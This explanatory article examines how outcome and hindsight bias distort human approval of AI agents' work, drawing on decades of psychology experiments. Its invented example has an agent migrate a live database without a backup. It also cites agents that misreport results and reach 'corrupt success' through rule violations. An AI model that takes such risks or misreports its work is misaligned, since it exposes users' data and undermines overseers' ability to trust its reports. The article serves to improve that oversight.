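# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in the approval of AI agent work

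## What does an approver of agent work judge, and how can knowing the result distort it?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the result adds no information about the decision's quality. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known result as more likely or more foreseeable than it was beforehand. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly by asking people to judge past events or other people's choices. Both biases are relevant to approving AI agents' work because approvers often know how a task ended before they look at how the agent did it.

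An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files, querying databases or clicking through websites. Most of what researchers know about approving agents' work comes from agents that write software. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported using agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did.

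### Runs, traces and run reports

An agent run is one task, from the instruction to the final result. The trace is the step-by-step record of the run that a reviewer can read. The run report is a short account at the end, usually written by the agent, of what it did and how the task turned out.

The result itself is different from all of these. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the environment in which the agent worked. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying that it has booked the flight, but the flight is booked only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

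Traces can be long. In Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, the user sees a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a "Final Answer" with a summary of the process. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use it, and many of them found the record wordy and hard to come back to. One participant, ordering a pizza with side dishes, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. An approver who reads "done" has therefore learned what the agent wrote about the result, which is usually but not always good evidence of the result itself.

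### An invented example: the customer table

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to convert a company's customer table to a new format. The agent converts the table directly on the live database, while customers are using it, without taking a backup first. Given what could be known beforehand, the migration has an 8% risk of losing customer data. A backup would have taken a few minutes and removed most of that risk. The migration works, and the run report correctly records it as a success.

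The process (the choices made during the run) was bad, judged by what could be known at the time, but the finished table doesn't show that. If a hundred companies let an agent do exactly this, about 92 would get a good table and about eight would lose data. An approver who judged only by results would praise the 92 runs and condemn the eight, although the decision was the same in every run.

The 8% also appears in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), the paper that gave outcome bias its standard experimental form. Its subjects judged a physician who went ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. The heart patient could not have the benefit of surgery without that risk, and Baron and Hershey picked 8% to make the choice look difficult. The agent, however, could have had the new table at a much smaller risk, so its choice wasn't difficult.

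As for the stakes, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about the company's coding agent, describes a scale of harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, and deleting rows from a live production database is a 7.

### Three moments of approval

An approver can permit an action before it happens, accept a run after it has finished, or expand what the agent is allowed to do in future. The approver knows different things about the results in each case.

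**Permitting an action.** *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where the agent can ask the user to approve or reject an action before it writes a file, runs a command or submits a job. Edits inside the user's own project don't require approval, but writes elsewhere in the home directory always do, since they could alter the agent's own permission settings. A user can also approve a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) mentions the coding agent Devin, which has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code.

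When the agent asks an engineer for permission to migrate the table, the migration has no result yet that could bias her judgment. She can consider the 8% and the missing backup, but the results of past actions can still influence her. If the agent migrated five other tables last month and all went well, she may look less closely at the sixth request. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one of them described the habit: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

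Someone who approves an action without reading the request hasn't judged the decision at all, so careless approval is not in itself evidence of outcome bias. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of plans. The company acknowledges that most of the single-action requests are probably for harmless commands, and people who see dozens of them a day stop reading. Anthropic's engineers call this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do.

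People are also handing some of this first kind of approval to software. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in a mode where an automated classifier checks each action in place of the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the customer table is a clear example. For more routine work, people make fewer decisions before the agent acts and do more of their judging afterwards.

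**Accepting a finished run.** The approver now has the product, the run report and perhaps some test results, and she can open the trace. She knows the result, or thinks she does, so both biases can have their full effect. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one user who seldom went through what the agent was doing unless something was not working, and another who did not care about the commands as long as the agent reached the goal. These few remarks from a small set of interviews illustrate the habit but do not show how common it is.

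An approver can check the product carefully without checking the process. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about both. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. If an agent deletes data or reads a file of passwords along the way, the finished code can look the same as if it hadn't. The engineer could inspect every column of the new customer table without learning that there was no backup.

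**Widening permissions.** After a series of runs, the approver may decide that the agent no longer needs to ask for permission. In Claude Code, she can write a rule that allows certain commands, click "don't ask again", or turn the prompts off. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news item on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that experienced users approve automatically more often and also interrupt the agent more often.

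The approver is now forecasting future runs from a record of past ones. If she recorded only how they ended, the record can mislead her badly. Suppose an agent never makes a backup and has an 8% chance of losing data in each migration, independent of the others. Its chance of getting through ten migrations without losing anything is 0.92^10, or about 43%, so ten clean results are not much reason to let it do the eleventh without asking.

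When asked, developers seem to recognize that results are not enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the answers about what would earn an agent more autonomy called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A backup, for example, makes a migration reversible. The survey covers only what developers say they want, so it can't show whether they apply that standard after a run of successes.

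### Flawed successes and silent defects

Decision analysts sort decisions separately by process and by result. The grid below does this for the customer table example. The nicknames for its four cells come from an article on decision quality in Amstat News (2026), the magazine of the American Statistical Association.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | The agent makes a backup and the migration works ("deserved win") | The agent makes a backup, the migration fails anyway, and the site is down for an hour while engineers restore the table ("bad beat") |
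| **Flawed process** | The agent makes no backup and the migration works ("dumb luck") | The agent makes no backup and the company loses customer data ("just deserts") |

Amstat News advises people to judge decisions by their process, and observes that the instinct is to judge by outcome. An approver who punishes a sound decision because it turned out badly may drop a procedure that was right. One who rewards a poor decision because it turned out well will get more decisions like it, and sooner or later one will turn out badly.

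The lower left cell holds the flawed success, a run that reaches the correct result but breaks a rule, takes an undue risk or skips a needed check along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for much the same thing, where an agent reaches the correct final state through procedural violations. Their term includes runs that an engineer might not think of, such as one where the agent changes a booking correctly but misinforms the customer about the airline's rules. Other violations are slight. For example, *Willful Disobedience* (2026) counts an agent sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade but which need not change the final database. Because flawed successes range from minor procedural breaches to runs that put customer records at risk, a count of them means little unless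 it is broken down by kind.

A silent defect is a wrong result that passes the visible checks and so looks like a success. Dissanayake and colleagues built such defects into programming tasks for an experiment. The agent's code passed the checks but violated a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. In the customer table, the agent might have made its backup and done everything in the proper order, but the new format cuts off surnames after twenty letters. The row counts match, so nobody notices until a customer complains.

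The approver has put such a run in the left-hand column, but it belongs in the right. A better test of the table would expose the shortened surnames, but the approver can find the missing backup only by looking at the trace, because skipping the backup doesn't damage the table. Both faults can also occur in the same run, leaving the company with damaged surnames and no copy from which to repair them.

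### Two routes from the result to the rating

Suppose the approver does read the trace and sees that there was no backup. Knowing that the migration worked can still change her opinion of that choice, and it can do so in two ways, which Baron and Hershey set out in a small diagram. Adapted to the terms used here, it looks like this:

```
known result ------------------------------------> rating of the decision
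     |                                                       ^
     |                                                       |
     +-----> judged probability of the result ---------------+
```

The upper arrow shows the direct route. An engineer agrees that the risk was 8% but still rates the decision more favorably than she would have if the data had been lost. This is outcome bias in the strict sense, and it is the effect Baron and Hershey set out to test. They told their subjects the probabilities, so that a difference in ratings between success and failure could not easily come from different beliefs about the odds.

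The lower route begins with hindsight bias. A second engineer sees that the migration worked and comes to feel that it was always going to work. Asked what the risk had been, he says 2%, and he then rates the decision as one that ran a 2% risk. His rating may be consistent with his estimate, but the estimate is wrong. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, found that people who learned of an outcome assigned it a higher likelihood afterwards. He called the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable "creeping determinism", according to a summary by a US health agency (AHRQ PSNet, *Hindsight ? foresight*, 2005).

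Hindsight bias is only the first half of that lower route. It is a mistake about a probability, and it leads to a mistake about a decision when somebody uses that probability to judge the decision. Baron and Hershey thought this likely but noted that, as of 1988, nobody had shown it. They also expected the two biases to add to each other in ordinary life, where nobody tells the judge the correct odds.

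Much of the writing on hindsight starts from a bad result. Henriksen and Kaplan (2003), in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, warn that investigators of medical errors who start from the known harm can miss the uncertainty the staff faced and why their actions made sense at the time. An investigator who misses these things judges the staff too harshly. In the customer table case, the approver is instead too lenient, because the known result is a success and the danger seems smaller in retrospect.

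It is sometimes reasonable to use the result when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey distinguish between what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If the decision maker had information that the judge lacks, a good result is some evidence that the information was good. For example, the agent may have found that the hosting company copies the database every night, while the engineer reading the run report doesn't know this. The success should then raise her opinion of the decision a little. Once the trace has shown her everything the agent had to go on, including that there was no such copy, the success gives her no further evidence about the decision, and rating the decision higher because it succeeded is outcome bias.

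## How much does a known result change the rating of a decision?

Baron and Hershey designed their experiments so that the judge would know everything the decision maker knew, because a shift in ratings is otherwise hard to interpret. They discuss an earlier study by Mitchell and Kalb (1981), in which nurses read about a colleague's lapse, such as leaving a bed rail down. Knowing whether the patient fell changed how responsible the nurses held the colleague and how likely they thought a fall had been. That could be hindsight bias, or the nurses may have been reasoning sensibly about facts missing from the story, since a fall suggests that the patient was restless, which the colleague could have seen.

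To close this gap, Baron and Hershey stated the odds and, in later experiments, told subjects that the decision maker had no relevant information beyond what the subjects were reading. They also asked about the "quality of thinking" behind a decision rather than blame, because people can have good reasons to punish a worse accident more severely, such as setting a clear precedent, even if they don't think the decision was any worse.

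### Surgery and diagnostic tests

In Experiment 1, twenty undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). A rating of 1 meant the decision was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable, and 0 meant the two were equally good. Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed only in their outcome.

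Two of the pairs used the bypass operation with the 8% death rate. The patient was a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of chest pain, and the operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. When his physician decided to operate, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died.

Over all seven pairs, success added 0.70 points to the rating. Students rated the success case higher in 44.3% of pairs, the failure case higher in 9.3%, and both the same in 46.4%. The effect reached 1.23 points for a physician's choice between two diagnostic tests, but was absent when a physician ordered a test too inaccurate to affect the treatment. In the latter case, the result was whether an antibiotic cured the infection, so the students may have seen no connection between it and ordering the test.

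A student might suspect that a physician knows more than the story states. There is less reason to suspect this of a patient who decides for himself, and in those pairs the effect was smaller but still present, at 0.48 points compared with 0.80 for physicians.

Afterwards, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not considered results, yet all four had rated the successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. Eight people are too few to show how common this mismatch is.

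Experiment 2 repeated the surgery cases with 41 subjects and a finer scale, from −30 to 30. Success added about 5 points when the physician decided and about 4 when the patient did. It also included a new case that makes it possible to compare the effect of the result with the effect of the decision itself. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. By Bayes' rule, a positive X-ray raises her probability of cancer to

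0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 17%,

which is still below the threshold. The X-ray can't justify treatment, and since it has a cost and a danger of its own, the right decision is to skip it.

The subjects saw it the other way round:

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray ordered | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| X-ray skipped | −1.0 | −9.3 |

Learning that the woman had cancer lowered the ratings by 5.6 and 8.3 points, while skipping the X-ray lowered them by about 18 to 20. The subjects were mistaken about which decision was better, but their opinion of the decision affected their ratings more than the result did. Even when skipping the X-ray turned out well, they rated it below taking an X-ray that missed a cancer.

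### Gambles with stated odds

Subjects may not have believed that 8% was all there was to know, since medical decisions are rarely as simple as these stories. In Experiment 3, forty subjects therefore judged choices between monetary gambles that depended on the spin of a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could have had more information. In one case, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Subjects rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on the 60-point scale when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Over four such pairs, winning added 9.91 points, about twice the effect of a successful operation.

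Subjects also reacted to results that never happened. If the man took the sure $200, he still learned how the gamble would have ended. Baron and Hershey report an average rating of 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, although he received $200 either way. The effect of these forgone results averaged 5.03 points. An agent that makes a backup before a migration and turns out not to need it is in a similar position. If the gambles are any guide, an approver who sees that the migration went smoothly may think less of the time spent on the backup. However, no one in this experiment judged anything like a software task.

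Here too, a good result didn't override subjects' opinion of the choice itself. When a person took a 50% chance of $200 over a sure $100, subjects rated the decision −8.9 after a loss and 3.0 after a win. They gave 12.4 to someone who took the sure $100 and then learned that the gamble would have paid, even though that person ended up with half as much money as the winning gambler.

### Competence and willingness to delegate

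"Bad decision" can mean a decision that ended badly, and some subjects may have read the question that way. In Experiment 4, Baron and Hershey asked all subjects whether results ought to count, and analyzed ratings only from those who said no. They also asked subjects to predict the physician's future competence as a decision maker, on a scale from 0 to 100, and to imagine that patients would use the prediction to choose a physician. Hospital staff performed the operations, so a death was not evidence about the physician's surgical skill.

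The effects were small. Among 29 people who said that results should not affect a rating of the decision, success added 2.90 points on the 60-point scale. Among 25 who said the same about competence, it added 3.41 points out of 100. Most of the competence effect comes from a single pair, a heart operation for which two hospital studies gave different death rates. In that pair, the physician's competence was rated 77.8 after a success and 66.2 after a death. The other five pairs average 1.8 points, and in one of them the rating was slightly lower after a success. The experiment is decent evidence that people who say results should not count still respond to them, but weaker evidence that one result changes a reputation much.

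Experiment 5 asked about delegation, and each subject now saw only one result. The subjects were 111 students in Baron's own course on thinking and decision making. They imagined a classmate choosing gambles for both of them, with $20 each at stake every time. They first said whether they would let the classmate make two more choices at various prices, from receiving $5 to paying $5. Then they read how the classmate had done and answered again.

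The classmate had chosen between two decks of cards, and a red card won. An ordinary deck held 26 red and 26 black cards, and a "mystery deck" held an unknown mixture. The classmate drew once from each deck and either won both times or lost both times.

| Classmate's draws | More willing to delegate | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
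| Ordinary deck first, won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

A careful student could have judged the classmate by the second choice of deck rather than by luck. Drawing a red card from the mystery deck is evidence that it holds many red cards. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next card from that deck is red is about two in three after a red card and about one in three after a black card. In the ordinary deck, the chance is one in two. The classmate who started with the mystery deck moved to the ordinary deck in both versions, so the one who lost had made the better second choice. Yet students became less willing to delegate to the loser and more willing to delegate to the winner.

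This experiment is the closest in the paper to an approver's decision about whether an agent may act without asking. But the situation was imaginary, and 67 of the 111 students didn't change their answers.

### One result per person

Experiments 1 to 4 showed every subject both versions of each case, some distance apart in the questionnaire. This makes small effects easier to detect, because each person serves as their own comparison, but it also tends to shrink the effects. Many subjects in Experiment 1 said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it whatever the result, which helps explain why nearly half the pairs received equal ratings. An approver sees only one result for a run and can't compare it with a version that ended differently.

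Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the bypass cases in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showing each person only one result. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Their final sample was 692 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read that either the physician or the patient had chosen the operation, and that it had succeeded or failed.

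| Who decided | Average after success | Average after failure | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The last column is Cohen's d, the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of individual ratings within the groups. For physicians, the gap was 1.36 points and the standard deviation was about 1.25, so d is about 1.1. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 1.1 means that a randomly chosen person who read about a success will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about a failure about 78% of the time. With a d of 0.77 the figure is about 71%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

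These effects are large for a one-word change in a story, and larger than in 1988, when the same cases on the same scale produced gaps of 0.90 for the physician and 0.25 for the patient. Showing each person only one result probably accounts for some of the increase, but it wasn't the only change. Before rating anything, participants had to correctly answer four questions about the story, including whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to the result or suggested that it was supposed to matter.

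The physician's figure is also harder to interpret because some participants explained a low rating by saying that the patient should have made the choice himself. Aiyer and colleagues counted 29 ethical objections like this when the physician's operation failed and 16 when it succeeded. They counted three in total when the patient decided, so the 0.77 for patients is the cleaner estimate.

Individual ratings also varied more after a failure than after a success, by about 1.4 to 1.6 points around the average compared with about 0.8. People were divided over whether the operation had been a good idea when the patient died, but came closer to agreeing that it had been when the patient recovered.

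Participants in 2023 also disagreed with the Pennsylvania students about whether results should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), they averaged more than 4. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they still rated successes 0.75 points higher than failures (d = 0.64). With so few people, the true effect could be considerably weaker or stronger (the reported range for d is 0.21 to 1.08), but the difference is in the same direction as in the students' 1988 ratings.

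Most of the other participants apparently thought they were right to count the result. This complicates the usual picture of outcome bias as a slip that people would correct if they noticed it. Telling these participants that the result influenced their ratings would correct nothing, since they would agree and see no problem. However, when Aiyer and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings, only about one in six mentioned the result. Some may not have decided that results should count until they were asked whether they should.

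The studies used different scales, so it helps to express each effect as a share of the full length of its scale:

| Experiment | What people rated | Effect of a good result | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, Experiment 1 | Medical decisions | 0.70 of 6 points | 12% |
| 1988, Experiment 2 | Surgery chosen by physician | 4.97 of 60 | 8% |
| 1988, Experiment 3 | Gambles | 9.91 of 60 | 17% |
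| 1988, Experiment 4 | Medical decisions | 2.90 of 60 | 5% |
| 1988, Experiment 4 | Future competence | 3.41 of 100 | 3% |
| 2023 replication | Surgery chosen by physician | 1.36 of 6 | 23% |
| 2023 replication | Surgery chosen by patient | 0.86 of 6 | 14% |

The effect has the same direction in every row, but its size varies by a factor of about seven, so no single figure from these experiments is a reliable estimate for another setting.

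### Why would a result count at all?

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people overuse a good rule of thumb. Outside the laboratory, a judge seldom knows everything the decision maker knew, so a bad result is a fair sign of a bad decision. People learn this rule where it works and keep using it even when they have all of that information. A few subjects in Experiment 4 stated the rule in roughly those words. The explanation fits all the data, but it would also have fit a larger or smaller effect, and none of the five experiments tests it directly.

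Another plausible explanation is that subjects didn't believe the instructions and assumed that the decision maker knew more than they were told. Baron and Hershey concede that this may have happened. It would explain the surgery results better than the gamble results, since nobody has inside information about a fair roulette wheel. But the gambles produced the biggest effect in the 1988 paper.

**Salience of arguments.** A death on the operating table brings the risk of death to mind, and a recovery brings the benefits to mind. The judge then reweighs the arguments and gives more weight to that side. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking subjects, after each rating, how important various considerations were, such as that the operation might cause death, which would be worse than ten more years with pain. If salience is the cause, subjects who see a good result should rate the arguments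 for the decision as more important relative to those against it.

In Experiment 2 the importance ratings of the arguments shifted with the result when the physician chose surgery, but not reliably when the patient chose it or in the X-ray cases, although the result changed the ratings of the decision in all of them. Baron and Hershey say that they can't explain the difference. In Experiment 3 the importance ratings shifted with the results people received but not reliably with the forgone ones, which had also changed the ratings of the decision. Salience can therefore explain only part of the effect. Even where the importance ratings fit that explanation, subjects had rated the decision first, so they may have adjusted the arguments to suit that rating.

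Some people may believe that a person who has been lucky is lucky by nature, or can sense what is coming. One subject in Experiment 4 wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions." Baron and Hershey did not test this idea directly.

In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) ran an experiment with real money, pairing participants in roles that amounted to a worker and an employer. The employer started with one winning number on a die and would win $6 if the die landed on a winning number. The worker could buy the employer up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each, and the number bought measured the worker's effort. The employer saw exactly how many the worker had bought and how the die landed, and could then pay to reduce the worker's earnings by up to $4.

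Employers took away about $1.50 on average after a losing roll and about 50 cents after a winning one. Bad luck cost the worker as much as a 1.4 standard deviation drop in effort. When employers had to decide before learning the roll, their punishments tracked effort twice as closely. Disappointment at losing $6 can't be the whole reason, because outsiders with nothing at stake punished bad luck just as heavily.

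Brownback and Kuhn then showed other outsiders one round of a worker's behavior and paid them for guessing the same worker's average effort over all 13 rounds. The roll doesn't help with this guess, but people guessed lower after bad luck, by as much as if the worker's effort in that round had been a quarter of a standard deviation lower. So people do infer something about character from luck. But if punishers had been responding only to their beliefs about the worker's character, bad luck should have affected the guesses as much as the punishments. It affected the guesses less than a fifth as much, so something else must have produced most of the punishment.

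Aiyer and colleagues tested three other possible explanations. Participants who read about a success thought it more likely that most people would have made the same choice, and the team estimated that this belief explained about 15% of the effect. But the analysis was exploratory, and the rating could instead cause the belief, since someone who thinks well of a decision will naturally suppose that others would make it too. Beliefs about whether results should count and beliefs about responsibility did not explain the effect. The team had expected participants to hold decision makers more responsible for failures, but participants held them more responsible for successes.

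### Close calls and missing baselines

Apart from the die game, all this evidence comes from short written cases with nothing at stake for the judge. The judges were students or online workers, and none reviewed work in a field they knew. Finding out whether training protects people from outcome bias requires studies of professionals.

The replication also rests on a single story, about a decision that could reasonably have gone either way, so the result could easily sway readers who had no firm opinion. Converting the customer table without a backup was clearly a bad decision, and an approver who recognizes this may be harder to sway. The X-ray and gamble experiments suggest this too, since subjects kept their preference between two choices even when the results favored the other one. But neither experiment included a decision that everyone recognized as reckless and that turned out well.

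Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues included a no-outcome control, a group who rate the decision without learning how it ended. The physician's 1.81 and 0.45 could therefore mean that success raised people's opinion of the operation, that death lowered it, or both. This matters for approving agents' work because most of the runs that reach an approver look like successes. Hiding a good result from the approver could change many of her decisions if success makes people lenient, but would change few if people are mainly harsh about failures.

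## Does success excuse a risky process among professionals?

The ratings of the bypass operation don't show whether success makes judges lenient, failure makes them harsh, or both. Only a control group that isn't told the outcome can settle this. Suppose engineers rate the decision to convert the customer table without a backup, on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, they give it a 6 if they learn that the migration worked and a 2 if they learn that the company lost data. If engineers who aren't told the result also give it a 2, the whole gap comes from leniency after success. If they give it a 6, the whole gap comes from harshness after failure, and if they give it a 4, each accounts for half.

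Even such a control isn't perfect, because people who read a case without its outcome may imagine one. A physician asked to review a colleague's decision may well suspect that the patient died. But most studies of outcome bias have no such control.

### Anesthesiologists reviewing other people's cases

Professionals might do better than students because they know what good practice in their field looks like. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested this with 112 practicing anesthesiologists and 21 cases of patient injury, covering eight recognized classes of anesthetic complication. For each case, the team wrote a second version that was identical except that a patient who had recovered was now permanently harmed, or the reverse. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate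 or impossible to judge.

The severity of the injury changed the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. When the team replaced a temporary injury with a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When they replaced a permanent injury with a temporary one, it rose by 28 points. Expertise didn't protect the reviewers from this bias, even though they were doing something close to their real work. According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report from a patient safety foundation, the cases came from a large study of closed insurance claims that depended on reviewers like these.

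The fall of 31 points and the rise of 28 both compare a permanent injury with a temporary one, and they differ only in which version was the real case. The study had no control in which the outcome was withheld, so these figures can't separate harshness about permanent injuries from leniency about temporary ones. Every patient was injured, so the study also can't show whether a good result would have excused poor care.

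### A dam manager who beats the odds

Mowen, in *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*, did include successes, and he varied the quality of the decision separately from its result. His subjects imagined living below a dam on a swollen river. The manager could release water early and flood some homes for certain, or hold it and hope that the rain would stop. If he held it and the rain went on, all 600 homes would flood. In every version he held the water. Mowen made this a good or a bad decision by changing the chance of more rain, which the subjects knew:

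| Study | Chance of more rain | Expected homes flooded if he holds | Homes flooded if he releases | Holding is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 200 | 400 | Good |
| 1 | 2 in 3 | 400 | 400 | Neutral |
| 1 | 4 in 5 | 480 | 400 | Bad |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 200 | 300 | Good |
| 2 | 2 in 3 | 400 | 300 | Bad |

The first study used 85 students in evening MBA courses. Whether it rained explained about 19% of the variation in their ratings of the decision, while the odds had no reliable effect. The students gave the best average rating to the manager who held the water despite a 4 in 5 chance of rain, when no rain followed. Mowen calls this a "hero effect", though the statistical evidence for it is weak.

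In the second study, 109 adults from clubs and church groups read a version that made the odds more obvious. They rated the bad decision lower than the good one when homes flooded, but their ratings of the two decisions did not differ significantly when the rain stopped. They also rated the manager as more competent when the rain stopped than when homes flooded (8.09 compared with 5.62 on an index made from two eight-point questions), and the odds had no reliable effect on that judgment.

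This is discouraging for an approver, because Mowen's subjects didn't separate good decisions from bad ones when the results were good, and most of the runs she sees have good results. The subjects had understood the odds, since the chance of rain affected what they said they would have done in the manager's place.

However, the bad decision in Mowen's study was fairly mild. Holding the water when the chance of a flood was 2 in 3 raised the expected loss from 300 homes to 400, but it also gave a 1 in 3 chance of losing none, so a sensible person might have chosen it. The agent that skipped a backup had no comparable excuse. The study also had no control group that judged the decisions without learning the outcome. We therefore can't tell whether the good result hid a difference between the decisions that people would otherwise have seen clearly, or the flood drew attention to the odds and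 exposed a difference they would otherwise have barely noticed.

*Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) cites an investment experiment by König-Kersting and colleagues in which investors rewarded an agent for a profit even if they had initially disagreed with the agent's strategy.

### Two studies with a baseline

Gino, Moore and Bazerman (2008), in *No harm, no foul*, asked people to judge questionable conduct. In one pair of stories, a drug researcher is a few data points short of a statistically significant result. In the first story, he puts back four patients he had excluded on technicalities, because he believes their data are valid, and the drug later kills six patients. In the second, he invents four data points, and the drug turns out to be safe and profitable. People who read the stories without their endings condemned the second researcher more,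 as they should, since he made up data, but people who read the endings condemned the first one more.

The readers who didn't get the endings were a no-outcome control, and comparison with them shows that knowing the results reversed the order of the two judgments. We can't tell from the reversal how much came from excusing the inventor and how much from blaming the other man. Another finding in the paper shows harshness after failure more clearly, because it compares people's judgments with their own earlier opinions. Some people who had accepted a behavior before they knew its consequences condemned it after learning that the consequences were bad.

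Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers. She denies this. *No harm, no foul* was not one of the four, but a replication by other researchers would make its result more secure.

The best evidence of leniency comes from research on near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) use the term for events in which chance helped to avert a failure, and argue that organizations learn less from these than from obvious failures. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen (2011) describe the near-miss experiments in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, an article for managers.

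In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and space industry contractors evaluated Chris, a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, Chris had skipped a peer review and the investigation of a possible design flaw. One group read that the mission went well. A second read that the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the craft could still send its data because the sun happened to be in the right position. A third read that the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost.

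Participants judged Chris about as favorably after the near miss as after the clean success, and less favorably after the loss. Those who read about the near miss learned that the flaw was real and that only the sun had saved the mission, but this didn't lower their opinion of a manager who had declined to look into it. No group rated Chris without hearing a result, so the experiment can't show whether the good endings raised the ratings or the bad one lowered them.

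Another experiment, by Dillon and Tinsley, did have a suitable comparison. Participants had to decide whether to keep driving a rover on Mars when a severe sandstorm was almost certain. The storm carried a 40% risk of catastrophic wheel failure. Only half the participants were told that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About 75% of those who knew about the lucky escapes drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups accepted that the risk was 40%.

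Participants who heard about past successes in storms were far more willing to take the risk than those who heard about no earlier storms. This resembles the decision to let an agent carry out its next migration without asking, after several migrations without a backup have gone well. Participants chose what to do next rather than rating someone else's past decision, so the experiment applies more to widening permissions than to accepting a finished run. The rover also wasn't real, and nobody lost anything if its wheels broke.

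### Auditors who checked and found nothing

Outcome bias can also discourage careful work. Auditors are supposed to exercise professional skepticism, which means questioning the evidence and investigating when something looks wrong. An investigation takes time, and the explanation often turns out to be innocent.

In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) asked 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, to evaluate an auditor called Sam. Sam notices that a sporting goods division reports 7% more revenue despite having about 20% fewer employees and 20% less production space. That could be a sign of fraud, so he does more testing and goes over budget. He finds that the division has moved some of its work overseas. In one version of the case the accounts are correct, and in the other the overseas operation has recorded revenue too early, which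 is a significant misstatement.

The evidence that prompted Sam's investigation was the same in both versions. The seniors rated his performance from −5 (below expectations) to +5 (above expectations), with 0 for meeting expectations. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) published a replication under the same main title, using 89 seniors with more experience of evaluating staff. The 2016 ratings below come from the version in which Sam had kept his supervisor informed, which the replication also used.

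| Seniors | Misstatement found | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 study | 3.18 | 1.69 |
| 2019 replication | 3.26 | 1.65 |

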